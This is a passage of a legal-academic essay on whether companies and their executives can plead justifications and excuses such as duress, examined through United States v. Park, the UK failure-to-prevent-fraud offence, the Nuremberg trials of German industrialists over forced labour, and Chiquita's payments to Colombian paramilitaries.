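A company can act only through people, so the law needs rules of attribution to settle whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. *The Assessment of Corporate Criminal Liability on the Basis of Corporate Identity* (Quaid, 1998) describes the two rules on which Canada and the United Kingdom then relied. Vicarious liability makes a company answer for what its agents do, whether or not the company itself was at fault, so what the operator did is enough to make the company liable. The identification doctrine treats the fault of very senior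 people as the company's own, so prosecutors must prove fault in someone like the operations director. The UK has since made companies liable for economic crimes by a wider group of senior managers, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill receives Royal Assent* (2023).

The identification doctrine works badly when many people each contribute a little to a disaster. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, an official inquiry found that several employees had made mistakes. Quaid points out that these mistakes together caused the ship to capsize, and that some of them followed from company policy. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter but did not win a conviction.

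Quaid prefers an approach that draws on the philosopher Peter French, who focuses on a company's policies and decision procedures. On this approach, an act belongs to the company if it carries out company policy and people decided on it under the company's rules. Their private motives don't affect this, so an operator who opens the valve in the hope of promotion still acts for the company.

Some scholars think that companies cannot really be to blame for anything. In her doctoral thesis, *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory* (2016), the legal philosopher Sylvia Rich quotes G.R. Sullivan's view that only good consequences can justify punishing them. If Sullivan is right, a company has no blame that an excuse could remove, and courts should ask only whether acquitting it would do more good than convicting it. But courts do convict companies, and companies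 offer defences, so we still need to know what a company would have to show for each defence to succeed.

The law can attribute an employee's act to the company without also attributing his excuse. Suppose the operator restarted the line because a caller threatened to kill his daughter. He probably has a defence of duress, since few parents could have refused. But the company could have required a second person to approve every restart, or given staff a way to raise the alarm. Rich (2018) argues in *Can Corporations Experience Duress?* that the law may therefore excuse every individual involved and still convict the company for the same act.

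An executive's excuse need not excuse the company either. The director may have had no way of knowing about the power supply because a maintenance engineer's report never reached him. His ignorance would then be blameless, but the company's would not be if a competent company would have made sure he saw the report. It would be worse still if managers had avoided asking what their engineers had found, which Quaid counts as wilful blindness by the company.

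### Whose reasons count

A company and its executives should be able to share a justification more easily than an excuse, because a justification concerns the act. But Fletcher and Gardner also require people to act for the reason that justifies the act, and people in the same company can do the same thing for different reasons.

Suppose the tank really is overheating. The operator wants to restart the line to save lives, but the director thinks he is exaggerating and orders the restart to meet a production target. The operator is justified and the director has no defence. Whether the company is justified depends on who had the authority to decide. If only the director could authorize a restart, the company acted to meet the target and is not justified. If its rules let operators restart the line in an emergency, and the operator would have done so without the director's order, the company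 has a good claim to have acted to save lives.

Boards are more complicated. Rich describes a company whose members vote on whether they love a film actor by voting separately on three components of love. The company turns out to love him although none of its members does. She adapts the example from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, and it works just as well for a lesser-evils defence. Imagine that three directors have to decide about the tank:

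| | Director A | Director B | Director C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a danger to life? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is a restart the only way to remove it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it worse than the risk of a burst line? | No | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three directors vote yes on each question, so a board that votes question by question will restart the line for what looks like a complete set of justifying reasons. Yet each director would have voted against a restart. If we identify the company's reasons by its procedures, it acted for a set of reasons that no single director accepted in full.

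This makes written records important. Minutes can show which question the board answered, and a risk analysis can show which dangers it considered and which alternatives it rejected. A document from before the decision is much better evidence than one from after the accident, which may show only that a good reason was available. But records can leave out the real reason. Rich imagines a board that votes to sell guns to drug dealers mainly because everyone is hungry and a yes vote will get them to lunch sooner, a reason the minutes would be unlikely to mention.

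A company's conduct is a useful check on its records. A company that feared an explosion would have moved people away from the tank. If it restarted the line and left the night shift working next to the tank, danger to life was probably not its reason for acting.

Quaid doubts that companies can have justifications at all, because they cannot die or suffer bodily harm. This is a good argument against letting a company plead self-defence on its own behalf. But the lesser-evils defence in section 3.02 also covers harm to other people, and an exploding tank would kill staff and neighbours.

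### Fear and role standards

Duress is harder for a company to plead than mistake, because duress is usually thought to depend on overwhelming fear. Rich answers that a company's desire for profit also exists only in people's minds, yet people readily attribute it to the company. In her view, only the members feel the fear, but it becomes the company's fear when it explains what the company does.

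She tests this with two imaginary arms companies, each with a board of five. At Guns Ltd., two directors want to sell weapons to a criminal gang and three do not. The gang kidnaps the child of one opponent, who changes his vote, and the sale passes three to two. Without the kidnapping the company would have refused, but Rich denies that it acted under duress, because most of the votes for the sale came from greed. At The Right Guns, only one director wants to sell. The gang kidnaps relatives of two others, and the sale again passes three to two. Rich accepts that this company acted out of fear, because two of the three votes for the sale did.

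Rich would still convict The Right Guns, because she thinks a company should have a defence of duress only when fear has taken hold of nearly everyone responsible for the decision. The two directors who voted no were not threatened, and she thinks they should have done more to stop the sale, even if that meant breaking the board's rules. She also argues that the law may expect more of a company than of a frightened individual, because people choose to create companies and receive privileges such as limited liability for doing so. She would excuse a company if all its night workers were threatened into handing over explosives that they knew a robber would use to blow up an empty building, because nobody else was there to decide. Her historical example is IG Farben, the chemical company whose directors pleaded fear of the Nazi state. On the opposing view, a company cannot plead fear because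 it feels none. Many philosophers who accept that companies can act deny that they have emotions, and Quaid says that necessity, self-defence and several other traditional defences cannot apply to them, although she mentions a suggestion that economic duress might. Rich's argument is more convincing for the night workers, provided the company had guarded its explosives properly, than for The Right Guns, where the two opponents may not have known about the kidnappings.

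Gardner's role standard, the courage or care that a role demands, looks easier for a company to meet, because we can judge its care from its staffing, training and checks without deciding whether it has feelings. But his account of duress still requires fear, so a company without fear could not plead duress. The role standard helps more with reasonable mistakes. *Group Excuse from Blameless Ignorance* (2021) argues that if groups are morally responsible at all, ignorance can plausibly excuse them as it excuses individuals. For example, a government might say that it did not know how infectious a new coronavirus variant was.

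A company could therefore meet a role standard much more often than it could show that it acted from overwhelming fear. But the standard would be high. A chemical company has engineers, maintenance records and time to plan for emergencies, so we can expect it to know things about its gauges that a night operator would not.

Tanguay-Renaud (2011), in *Puzzling About State Excuses as an Instance of Group Excuses*, considers similar objections to excusing states. States may have no feelings, and perhaps we should hold them to exceptionally high standards of impartiality and calm. He concludes that states may still have some excuses, though not quite the same ones as individuals. The second objection is weaker for an ordinary company, which is allowed to favour its own business in ways that a state is not allowed to favour some of its citizens.

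Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, argues that companies can act in blameworthy ways but lack the capacities that would make them fit targets for angry blame. A frightened parent offers an excuse in the hope that others will stop being angry with her. If Shoemaker is right, an excuse cannot do this for a company, though it could still spare the company a conviction and a fine.

### Competition as an excuse

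Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, ask whether competitive pressure could morally excuse companies that do wrong. They start from Thomas Hobbes's account of life without a common authority, in which people who keep the rules may fall prey to those who don't. From this they derive an excuse that applies when a person both has no assurance that others will follow the rules that protect her and has to break a rule to protect her vital interests.

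Silver and Garofalo think companies can meet the first condition even in a well-governed country. The state protects a company from arson and fraud, but it deliberately lets competitors drive the company out of business. Most individuals inside the company do not meet that condition, because the law and the welfare state usually protect their vital interests even if the company fails. An executive therefore cannot rely on the company's excuse. The threat of dismissal might sometimes count morally as duress, but section 2.09 does not cover threats to a person's livelihood.

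The excuse also requires a company's survival to matter morally for its own sake. Silver and Garofalo acknowledge that many defenders of corporate responsibility reject this. Even if we accept it, the wrongdoing must be necessary to avoid a net competitive disadvantage, and the excuse fails if reasonable managers would have seen a less unethical way to avoid one. The excuse doesn't protect the company from prosecution or victims' claims. The philosopher Joseph Heath would excuse companies only if they had lobbied for rules that would have removed the pressure. Silver and Garofalo think such lobbying is unlikely to cost enough to put a company at a disadvantage.

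The weakest step in the argument is from competitive disadvantage to danger. Companies can lose ground to rivals for years without coming close to failure. Silver and Garofalo quote Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, who told an Irish parliamentary inquiry that if the bank had stopped lending during the property bubble, competitors would have taken its customers within a week. But he also said that stopping would have hurt the bank less than the crash did, and that nobody there had the insight to see this. By his account, the bank had a safer choice, and its excuse would be ignorance. A court or an inquiry would then have to ask what a competent bank should have known.

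Silver and Garofalo add that the public may have no standing to blame companies for responding to competition that the public set up and benefits from. This argument has some force when the blame comes from consumers who enjoy the low prices, but much less when it comes from a burned technician.

### *United States v. Park*

Executives can also commit an offence by failing to control what their companies do. The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rat and mouse droppings in the Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but rodents had still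 contaminated some food.

The government charged Acme and Park with five counts of causing food to become adulterated. Acme pleaded guilty. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. But he admitted that mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, and that the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him, and the trial court fined him $50 on each count.

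An appeals court overturned the conviction, but the Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three. It held that the food and drug law gives responsible executives a duty to seek out and correct violations, and above all to set up measures to prevent them. Prosecutors do not have to prove that an executive knew about a violation. But the law does not require what is "objectively impossible", so an executive may claim that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. He has to produce some evidence of this, but the government must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power.

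An executive's claim that he was powerless is better described as a denial of wrongdoing than as an excuse, even though he admits that the food was contaminated and says that he could not help it. The law forbids an executive to leave his authority unused when he could have prevented or corrected a violation. If he had no such power, he did not break that rule, although the company broke the law. Prosecutors bear the burden of proof on this point, which supports this description but does not prove it, because a legal system can also require them to disprove an excuse.

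Park was closer to claiming that he had met the standard for his role. A president has to delegate, and trusting good subordinates is normally reasonable. The court thought that Park could no longer rely on this argument, because the Philadelphia letter had warned him that his system was failing. It also observed that a president might be able to deal promptly with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops. Gardner would discuss standards for a role under excuses, but here they help to define the offence. An executive who meets them has done no wrong himself, and any apology he makes is on the company's behalf.

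Justice Stewart, dissenting, agreed that executives owe a duty of care but thought the trial judge had not explained it. In his view, the judge had told the jurors little more than to convict Park if they found him responsible. The fine was small, but a first offence could bring a year in prison and a repeat offence three years. Stewart's objection is serious because jurors who do not know what an executive had to do cannot tell whether he failed to do it.

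Competitors' conduct would do little to help someone in Park's position, because dirty warehouses elsewhere in the industry would not show that he was powerless to clean his own. If he said that price competition had left no money for pest control, he would presumably have to show that cleaning the warehouses, or keeping food out of them, was impossible and not just expensive.

### Reasonable procedures

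The UK has applied a similar idea to companies themselves. Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organization commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or certain clients. An organization normally counts as large if it met two of three conditions in the previous financial year: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. According to the Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024), the offence came into effect on 1 September 2025, and prosecutors do not have to show that managers ordered or knew about the fraud.

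The organization has a defence if it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud, or if it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. *Countdown to Compliance*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the organization must prove this on the balance of probabilities. The Fraud Advisory Panel notes that the official guidance treats the compulsory company audit as helpful but insufficient.

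Suppose a salesman at the chemical company forges safety certificates to win a contract. The company had trained him, checked a sample of certificates and investigated complaints, but he got round the checks. The company can answer that it took the precautions the law could reasonably expect. Parliament calls this answer a defence, which suggests that the company did something wrong and needs a justification or an excuse. But the company does not claim that the forgery was right or that letting it happen prevented something worse, so it is not offering a justification. It does not seem to need an excuse either, because it is hard to say what a company that took those precautions did wrong.

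Dan-Cohen's distinction between rules for the public and rules for officials supports this. It may be undesirable for people to plan their conduct around a defence of duress, but companies are meant to plan around section 199. The Act requires the government to publish guidance on suitable procedures, and a company that introduces checks purely to secure the defence has done what Parliament hoped. In substance, then, the defence is a denial of wrongdoing that the company has to prove. Because the company bears the burden of proof, a court may convict one that had good procedures but kept poor records of them.

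Section 199 also avoids much of the difficulty about attribution. Quaid describes a defence in which a company argues that a rogue employee's act was not the company's own, because company policy prohibited it and the company had never condoned anything similar. That argument would not be a defence to a charge under section 199, because the offence does not depend on treating the fraud as the company's act. A written ban on forgery would count only as one of the company's precautions.

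Competitors' practices may be relevant to which precautions are reasonable. If most chemical companies check certificates with the laboratory that issued them, a company that does not will struggle to explain why. But if most companies do not check, it does not follow that skipping the check is reasonable, because a whole industry can neglect an easy and obvious precaution. A company that proves its defence has shown only that it was not guilty of failing to prevent the fraud. The salesman still defrauded the customer, and section 199 does not cover what the company owes the customer for that.

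## The German industrialists tried at Nuremberg, 1947–48

In 1947 and 1948, three American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried the leaders of three German industrial groups on charges that included using forced labour during the Second World War. The defendants could hardly deny that people had worked in their factories against their will. They mainly argued that the Nazi state had compelled them to use these workers.

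Friedrich Flick controlled a group of coal and steel companies with at least 120,000 employees, and stood trial with five associates. According to Lindner's *A History of the I.G. Farben Trial*, prosecutors charged 24 top managers of the chemical company IG Farben, but one was too ill to stand trial. The defendants in the third trial were Alfried Krupp, who owned the Krupp steel and arms company, and eleven of its officials.

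Germany had forcibly deported at least five million people from occupied countries to work for its war effort. That figure comes from the International Military Tribunal, which had already tried Hermann Göring and other Nazi leaders. German factories also used prisoners of war and concentration-camp inmates, and the charges against the industrialists covered all three groups.

The Allies prosecuted executives, not their companies. Control Council Law No. 10, the Allied law behind the trials, listed crimes that a "person" could commit. US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), the published judgment, treats Farben as the instrument through which its executives acted. The Allies had taken over the company's management and assets in July 1945. Flick and his associates objected that international law applied only to states and their officials, but their tribunal answered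 that it also binds private citizens. The trials therefore decided whether particular executives had a defence, but not whether a company could have one.

### The plea of necessity

The tribunals called the defence necessity. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) describes the system that the Flick defendants said left them no choice. The government set production quotas and punished managers who missed them. A plant short of workers had to tell the labour office, which sent whomever it chose, and managers could not effectively object. Anything that slowed war production counted as sabotage, for which the penalty was sometimes death. The prosecution admitted that the defendants had good reason to fear drastic action if they refused to take part.

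Krupp and his officials offered much the same defence. According to the judgment in the Mazal Library, they said that not enough other labour was available, and that the authorities would have made them suffer "dire consequences" if they had refused the labour they used.

In the Flick case, the prosecution pointed out that under Law No. 10 a government order could reduce a person's punishment but could not free him from responsibility. Duress could be a defence for civilians only if they faced a "clear and present danger", and the prosecution said that the defendants had not.

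The Flick tribunal rejected both arguments. It thought the rule about orders was never meant to abolish the defence of necessity. As for the danger, it reasoned that the secret police were always present and ready to punish anyone who obstructed official policy. In an argument that the Mazal Library also reproduces, defence counsel in the Farben trial went further. They claimed that life under the Nazis was itself a clear and present danger, so the defence should be available whenever refusing would have meant openly opposing a Nazi programme.

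The Farben tribunal tried to state the rule more exactly. An order is no defence in itself, but it becomes a complete defence if it leaves the recipient no "moral choice" except to obey. The tribunal took this phrase from the judgment on Göring and his co-defendants. It was not prepared to disbelieve the Farben executives when they said they had no choice. Open refusal would have looked like treason, and there was credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of one of them.

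### The verdicts

The tribunals accepted the plea for most of the Flick and Farben defendants, but for none of the Krupp defendants. The table gives the verdicts on forced labour. The Krupp sentences come from the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials*, and the Farben sentences come from another list in the same library. Each sentence covers all of that defendant's convictions.

| Trial | Convicted over forced labour | Acquitted on that charge |
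|---|---|---|
| Flick | Flick (7 years), Weiss (2½ years) | Steinbrinck, Burkart, Kaletsch, Terberger |
| IG Farben | Ambros and Dürrfeld (8 years each), ter Meer (7 years), Krauch and Bütefisch (6 years each) | 18 others |
| Krupp | Krupp and ten officials (Krupp and Müller received 12 years each) | Pfirsch |

Some of the men acquitted over forced labour still went to prison. Otto Steinbrinck received five years for belonging to the SS and supporting it financially. Eight of the eighteen Farben executives received sentences for plundering occupied countries. The Krupp tribunal also ordered Alfried Krupp's property confiscated, but in 1951 the US High Commissioner for Germany released him and gave the property back.

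### Who took the initiative?

The Flick tribunal convicted Flick and his nephew Bernhard Weiss over the use of prisoners of war at a factory that made railway freight cars. Weiss asked for a larger production quota, with Flick's knowledge and approval, and then helped obtain a large number of Russian prisoners of war to fill it. The tribunal counted freight cars as military equipment, so prisoners of war should not have been building them. It found that the company's management, not the government, had initiated the plan, and that Weiss and Flick had acted to keep the factory running near full capacity, not because of compulsion or fear.

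A manager who asked the labour office for workers to meet an existing quota was still acting under compulsion, even if he knew the office would send forced workers. He lost the defence if he took the initiative by asking for a bigger quota. The tribunal accepted that Weiss had been under some pressure even when he did this, because the war effort required everyone to run their factories at full capacity.

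The Farben tribunal turned this into a general rule that an executive cannot plead necessity if he was responsible for the existence or execution of the order, did more than it required, or acted on his own initiative. The first condition resembles the rules on prior fault, since nobody should be able to help bring about a decree and then use it as a defense. The tribunal cited a French court's conviction of the steel magnate Hermann Röchling, who had urged the government to conscript young Belgians for German industry, a scheme that would have supplied about 200,000 workers.

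The rule decided the case over Farben's factory at Auschwitz. In November 1940, the economics ministry approved a new synthetic rubber plant and told Farben to choose a site in Silesia. Otto Ambros, the company's rubber expert, recommended Auschwitz. It had coal, water and some safety from air raids, and the nearby concentration camp could supply labour. The tribunal found that the camp was an important reason for choosing the site, though perhaps not the decisive one, and that Farben had planned to use prisoners from the beginning. In October 1941 there were 2,700 men working on the site, including 1,300 from the camp. When prisoners became too weak to work, the SS was liable to send them to the gas chambers at Birkenau.

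Fritz ter Meer, Ambros's superior, testified that the camp's commandant had wanted to keep prisoners working inside the camp rather than send them to the site. This damaged ter Meer's own defence, because if the commandant was reluctant, someone at Farben had presumably pressed him. The tribunal concluded that the workers "were not forced upon Farben". The company had also paid for a separate camp, Monowitz, to house them.

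Carl Krauch, who chaired Farben's supervisory board while directing chemical production for the government, left even clearer evidence. In a January 1944 letter to a senior official, he praised the "initiative displayed by my staff in the procurement of labor" and asked that nobody repress it.

The tribunal did not hold the other executives responsible for what these men had done. Members of Farben's technical committee had approved money for workers' housing, including barracks for 160,000 foreign workers, and they knew that the company used forced labour. But each ran his own plant under government supervision and could plead necessity for what happened there. To convict them over Auschwitz, the tribunal required proof that they had known their colleagues were taking the initiative there, and it did not think the prosecution had provided any.

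Initiative is a useful test because outsiders can investigate it through records such as requests for larger quotas and minutes of meetings about where to build. But it is only indirect evidence of whether a manager was afraid. A frightened manager might volunteer for extra production to prove his loyalty, and an enthusiastic one might never need to volunteer because the government was already asking for everything he wanted to give.

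### A threat to the person or to the business

The Krupp tribunal paid more attention to what the defendants stood to lose. It reasoned that if Krupp had opposed the government's policy, he might have lost control of his company and his officials might have lost their jobs, but that this would not have entitled them to protect themselves at the expense of workers who had no choice. The tribunal added that even if the defendants had been sent to a concentration camp, they would have been no worse off than the people they were exposing to hunger and air raids, and that there were far more victims than defendants.

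The American Law Institute later made a similar distinction in its section on duress. The Flick and Farben acquittals are consistent with it, because those tribunals believed that the executives had risked imprisonment or death. But the Krupp tribunal's further point about concentration camps is hard to reconcile with the acquittals. If executives must accept being sent to a camp rather than put thousands of other people in comparable danger, Steinbrinck and the Farben plant managers should have lost their defence too.

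The tribunals also relied on different kinds of evidence about the threat. The Flick and Farben judges reasoned mainly from what the regime did to people who defied it. The Krupp judges required each defendant to have honestly believed that he was in danger, and they looked at the company's own dealings with the government. The Krupp approach is a better test of duress, because terror can be general without being the reason a particular executive acted, especially if he was on good terms with the people he claimed to fear.

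On a different charge, the Flick tribunal did look at what had happened to individuals. Flick and Steinbrinck belonged to a circle of businessmen who gave the SS leader Heinrich Himmler about a million marks a year, and Flick described his membership as a kind of insurance. Evidence showed that some members had left the circle and were still alive, although none was as prominent as Flick or Steinbrinck. The tribunal convicted both men on this charge and accepted fear of reprisals only as a reason for a lighter sentence.

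### Did the pressure change what they did?

The Krupp tribunal held that necessity is a defence only if compulsion overpowered the defendant's will, and not if he wanted the same thing as the people supposedly compelling him. Under this test, even an executive who faced a terrible threat has no defence of necessity if he wanted to do the act anyway. The tribunal found that the Krupp company had been eager to use forced labour.

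Paul Hebert, a law school dean from Louisiana and one of the Farben judges, applied the same test in his dissent of December 1948. He would have convicted every member of Farben's managing board over forced labour. In his view, the company had "willingly cooperated" and had gladly used each new source of workers. It had largely set its own quotas, because Krauch and other Farben planners had helped draw up the government's production programme.

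This test is close to Fletcher's and Gardner's requirement that people act for the reason they later give. The executives' fear could excuse them only if they had used forced labour because of it. An executive who wanted the workers anyway, like Fletcher's patient who punched his doctor, cannot rely on a threat that did not affect his decision.

Unwillingness is harder to define. The Flick tribunal found that the acquitted defendants had not wanted foreign workers or prisoners of war, and that some had had misgivings. The Farben majority likewise found that the company would have preferred free workers. Hebert thought this irrelevant, since plenty of criminals would prefer to get what they want without committing a crime. He noted that when the Farben executives did express concern about forced labour, it was about its inefficiency. He was right that this kind of reluctance should not count,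 because somebody who dislikes forced labour for being slow has not been pushed into doing what he thinks is wrong.

Hebert and the majority also disagreed about what to do when the evidence was unclear. The majority acquitted the plant managers because it was not convinced that they had shown initiative. Hebert objected that there was no substantial evidence that any of them had opposed the policy, so he in effect expected them to prove that they had been unwilling. Few people who lived under a dictatorship could produce such proof, since putting their objections in writing would have been dangerous. But a tribunal that acquits whenever it finds no sign of initiative will also acquit people who were willing to do what they were told.

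### Excusing or justifying?

The acquittals did not mean that the executives had done the right thing, although "necessity" is now the usual name for a justification. The Flick tribunal did little to make this clear when it quoted two passages from an American textbook, *Wharton's Criminal Law*. One makes necessity a defence if the act avoided a serious and irreparable evil, there was no other adequate escape, and the remedy was not out of proportion to the evil. This resembles the lesser-evils defence, though it would also fit the Canadian excuse in *Perka*. The other passage says that necessity "justifies" a man because "his will does not go along with the act", which is the reasoning behind an excuse, despite the verb.

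Rich equates the plea in the Farben trial with what lawyers now call duress, and thinks duress can be either a justification or an excuse, depending on whether the person chose the lesser evil. On that view, the Flick and Farben acquittals must have rested on excuse. Neither tribunal weighed the danger to a few executives against the enslavement of their workers, which was surely the greater evil. The judges asked whether these men could realistically have refused, which they would not have needed to ask if using forced labour had been right.

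Calling the acts justified would also have had absurd consequences. If a plant manager had been justified in holding a Polish labourer at his machine, the labourer would, on Fletcher's theory, have had no right to resist or run away. An excuse leaves the labourer's rights intact and leaves room for him to claim compensation. The Flick tribunal distinguished criminal from civil liability when it dealt with a French steelworks that Flick had taken over, observing that both could arise from the same transaction. The steelworks' owner intended to claim for his losses whatever happened to Flick.

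A manager might have had a justification if he had stayed in his post to protect the workers from someone worse. Some evidence supported this argument. The manager of Flick's plant at Gröditz tried to stop the SS from taking sick prisoners away to kill them, and the tribunal found that Flick's managers generally did what they could to provide better food and housing. But the tribunal used this evidence to reject the charge of mistreatment, and did not base the defence of necessity on it. To justify his conduct this way, a manager would have had to show that he kept using forced workers to protect them, and that they were better off as a result.

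The executives also could not justify themselves by pointing to Germany's desperate need for weapons. The Krupp tribunal rejected a similar argument when it discussed plunder. According to the passage in the Mazal Library, it held that the laws of war were written for emergencies, and that letting each side ignore them whenever it thought its position critical would abolish them. Section 3.02 likewise gives no defence where lawmakers have settled the matter.

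### Were the tribunals too lenient?

Hebert's dissent is also the most detailed argument that the Farben tribunal was too lenient. His broadest objection was that the majority had given governments a way to license war crimes. A dictatorship would only have to issue compulsory regulations and terrorize its citizens to give everyone who carried out the regulations a defence. He feared that Hitler alone would end up being responsible. He thought Law No. 10 had ruled this out by allowing government orders to count only towards a lighter sentence.

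The Flick tribunal had anticipated some of this criticism. It said that people might accuse it of "wreaking vengeance rather than administering justice" if it refused to consider the defence at all. It also distinguished Flick's associates from Albert Speer and Walther Funk, ministers whom the International Military Tribunal had convicted partly over forced labour, because Speer and Funk were among the officials responsible for the programme. The Farben majority's rule likewise barred people from pleading an order they were responsible for. So Hebert exaggerated when he said that only Hitler would be left. His worry about future governments was more serious. Dan-Cohen saw the same problem in letting the public hear of rules meant for judges.

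Hebert also doubted that the executives had been as helpless as they claimed. He thought people with their influence and technical knowledge could have avoided using so much forced labour without the government noticing, but he did not explain how. In Gardner's terms, he was holding them to the standard of their role, whereas the majority said little about whether the head of a large company should show more courage or ingenuity than anyone else. He dismissed the majority's view of what Hitler would have done as speculation, but his own suggestion was also speculative. The best evidence for it is the majority's account of Farben's Bitterfeld works, which shows that the company's managers could sometimes refuse. They protested against the Gestapo's plan to hang five Russians and would not cooperate, "at no little risk". However, they did not save the men, and refusing to help at an execution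 was different from refusing to meet a quota.

Hebert's argument was stronger on the board's knowledge of Auschwitz. He did not believe that directors had approved enormous sums for the factory without learning who was building it. By the end of 1943 more than 7,000 prisoners were on the project, and several directors had visited. Krauch had said in a pretrial statement that the board was told about the prisoners "and did not protest". Hebert compared the directors to an assistant superintendent at a Colorado cotton mill, whom a court had convicted in 1904 over the employment of a child. There was no proof that the superintendent had hired the child, but he should have known about the employment and could have prevented it. The court in *Park* later applied similar reasoning to a dirty warehouse.

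The majority might answer that enslavement is a much graver crime than breaking a child-labour law, and that a court should not convict anyone of it merely for failing to ask questions. That is a good reply to the comparison with the cotton mill, but Hebert's main claim was that the directors actually knew. If he was right, their fear of the government is a weak excuse for approving the project, because the majority itself found that nobody forced Farben to build at Auschwitz.

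## Chiquita's payments to Colombian paramilitaries

From 1997 to 2004 the American company Chiquita Brands International paid the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia (AUC), a right-wing paramilitary group that was killing civilians in the regions where Chiquita grew bananas. Chiquita later said it had paid to protect its workers from the group. Chiquita could sell its Colombian farms, and did so in 2004, whereas Flick and Krupp could hardly have moved their steelworks out of Nazi Germany. Chiquita's defence therefore depends largely on why it did not sell sooner.

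### More than a hundred payments

Chiquita's subsidiary Banadex farmed in Urabá and Santa Marta, two regions that armed groups fought over during Colombia's civil war. It had paid left-wing guerrillas there since about 1989. In 1997 the AUC was about to drive the largest guerrilla army, the FARC, out of Urabá. The AUC's leader, Carlos Castaño, met Banadex's general manager and told him to start paying the AUC. According to the US *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2007), Castaño made it clear without saying so that refusing could lead to physical harm to Banadex's staff and property.

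The AUC set the payments by a formula tied to banana production, and Banadex paid nearly every month. At first it wrote cheques to "convivirs", private security companies that the Colombian government licensed and the AUC used as fronts. Banadex booked these as security payments, although the convivirs never supplied it with guards or fences. From June 2002 it paid the AUC in Santa Marta in cash, using a procedure that Chiquita's senior officers had designed and that kept the AUC's name out of the books. The US Department of Justice's *Chiquita Brands International Pleads Guilty* (2007) reports over 100 payments totalling more than $1.7 million.

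In September 2000, the audit committee of Chiquita's board heard that the money was going to the AUC. Notes of the meeting describe the payments as extortion but record no discussion of stopping them. One director asked whether the company could reduce the amount per box.

On 10 September 2001 the US government designated the AUC a foreign terrorist organization, which made the payments a federal crime. In February 2003 Chiquita's outside lawyers told it to stop paying at once. Their notes from March read: "You voluntarily put yourself in this position. Duress defense can wear out through repetition." The lawyers also wrote that Chiquita should leave Colombia. When the full board discussed the payments on 3 April, one director suggested considering withdrawal from the country. The board decided instead to tell the Department of Justice about the payments, and senior officers instructed their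 subordinates to keep paying.

### The disclosure and the guilty plea

Chiquita's representatives met Justice Department officials on 24 April 2003 and said the company had been paying under threat of violence. The officials replied that the payments were illegal and could not continue. They conceded that the question of continued payments was complicated, but said the threats did not amount to true duress because Banadex could legally withdraw from Colombia. Chiquita made 20 more payments over the next nine months, totaling more than $300,000.

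Fernando Aguirre became chief executive in January 2004 and within a month decided to stop the payments. The last cheque cleared on 4 February, and Chiquita sold Banadex to a Colombian buyer that June.

In March 2007 the company pleaded guilty to one count of engaging in transactions with a designated terrorist group. It agreed to a $25 million fine, five years' probation and a compliance programme. The maximum fine was $98.8 million, twice what the company had earned from Colombian bananas between the AUC's designation and January 2004. JURIST's *Chiquita Ordered to Pay $38M for Financing Violent Paramilitary Forces in Colombia* (2024) reports that Aguirre said Chiquita had been forced to pay to "safeguard our workforce".

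Because Chiquita pleaded guilty, no criminal court ruled on whether it had acted under duress. The prosecutors called its motives irrelevant to its guilt, although they accepted that some of its officers firmly believed they were only protecting employees. The fine went to the government, so the families of the AUC's victims had to sue for compensation.

### Duress before a Florida jury

Hundreds of these claims came before Kenneth Marra, a judge on the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida. In earlier lawsuits over Americans killed by the FARC, Marra had rejected Chiquita's duress defence without a trial, in *In re Chiquita Brands International, Inc* (2018). But when families of the AUC's victims asked for the same ruling, he refused, in *In re* (2022). This left the defence to a jury, which in 2024 heard a test case about nine killings.

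To establish its defence, Chiquita had to prove, among other things, that the AUC had threatened it and that it had no reasonable alternative to paying. On 10 June 2024 the jury found that it had proved neither, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group whose analyst Michael Evans testified for the families. The jury also found that the AUC had committed eight of the nine murders, that Chiquita had not acted as a reasonable businessperson, and that it had knowingly given the AUC substantial help, creating a foreseeable risk to others.

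The jury found that Chiquita had not proved a threat, although in 2007 both the company and the prosecutors had accepted that Castaño made an implied one. The company's own witnesses damaged its case. By the Archive's account, Banadex's former general manager, Charles Keiser, admitted that the meeting with Castaño had almost no bearing on the decision to pay. Several witnesses said that the AUC had never threatened the company. Evans had also found payments to convivirs from 1995, two years before the meeting. The jury could reach its finding without concluding that Chiquita's staff were safe. Even a proven threat would not have been enough, since the company also failed to show that it had no reasonable alternative.

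The jury awarded $38.3 million to 16 relatives of the dead, as Claims Journal's *Jury Says Chiquita Brands Must Pay $38M for Colombia Deaths* (2024) reported. That October, Marra refused to cut the awards to about $50,000 each, according to EarthRights International (2024), which represented some of the families.

Chiquita appealed. The law firm Freshfields thought a reversal entirely possible in its report of the hearing on 30 January 2026, *The 11th Circuit Casts Doubt on Terrorism Jury Verdict* (2026). Two of the judges worried that Marra had given the jury the wrong law on causation. Chiquita also objected to the damages and the exclusion of evidence of witness tampering. None of these arguments directly challenges the jury's findings on duress, though a new trial might reopen them. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

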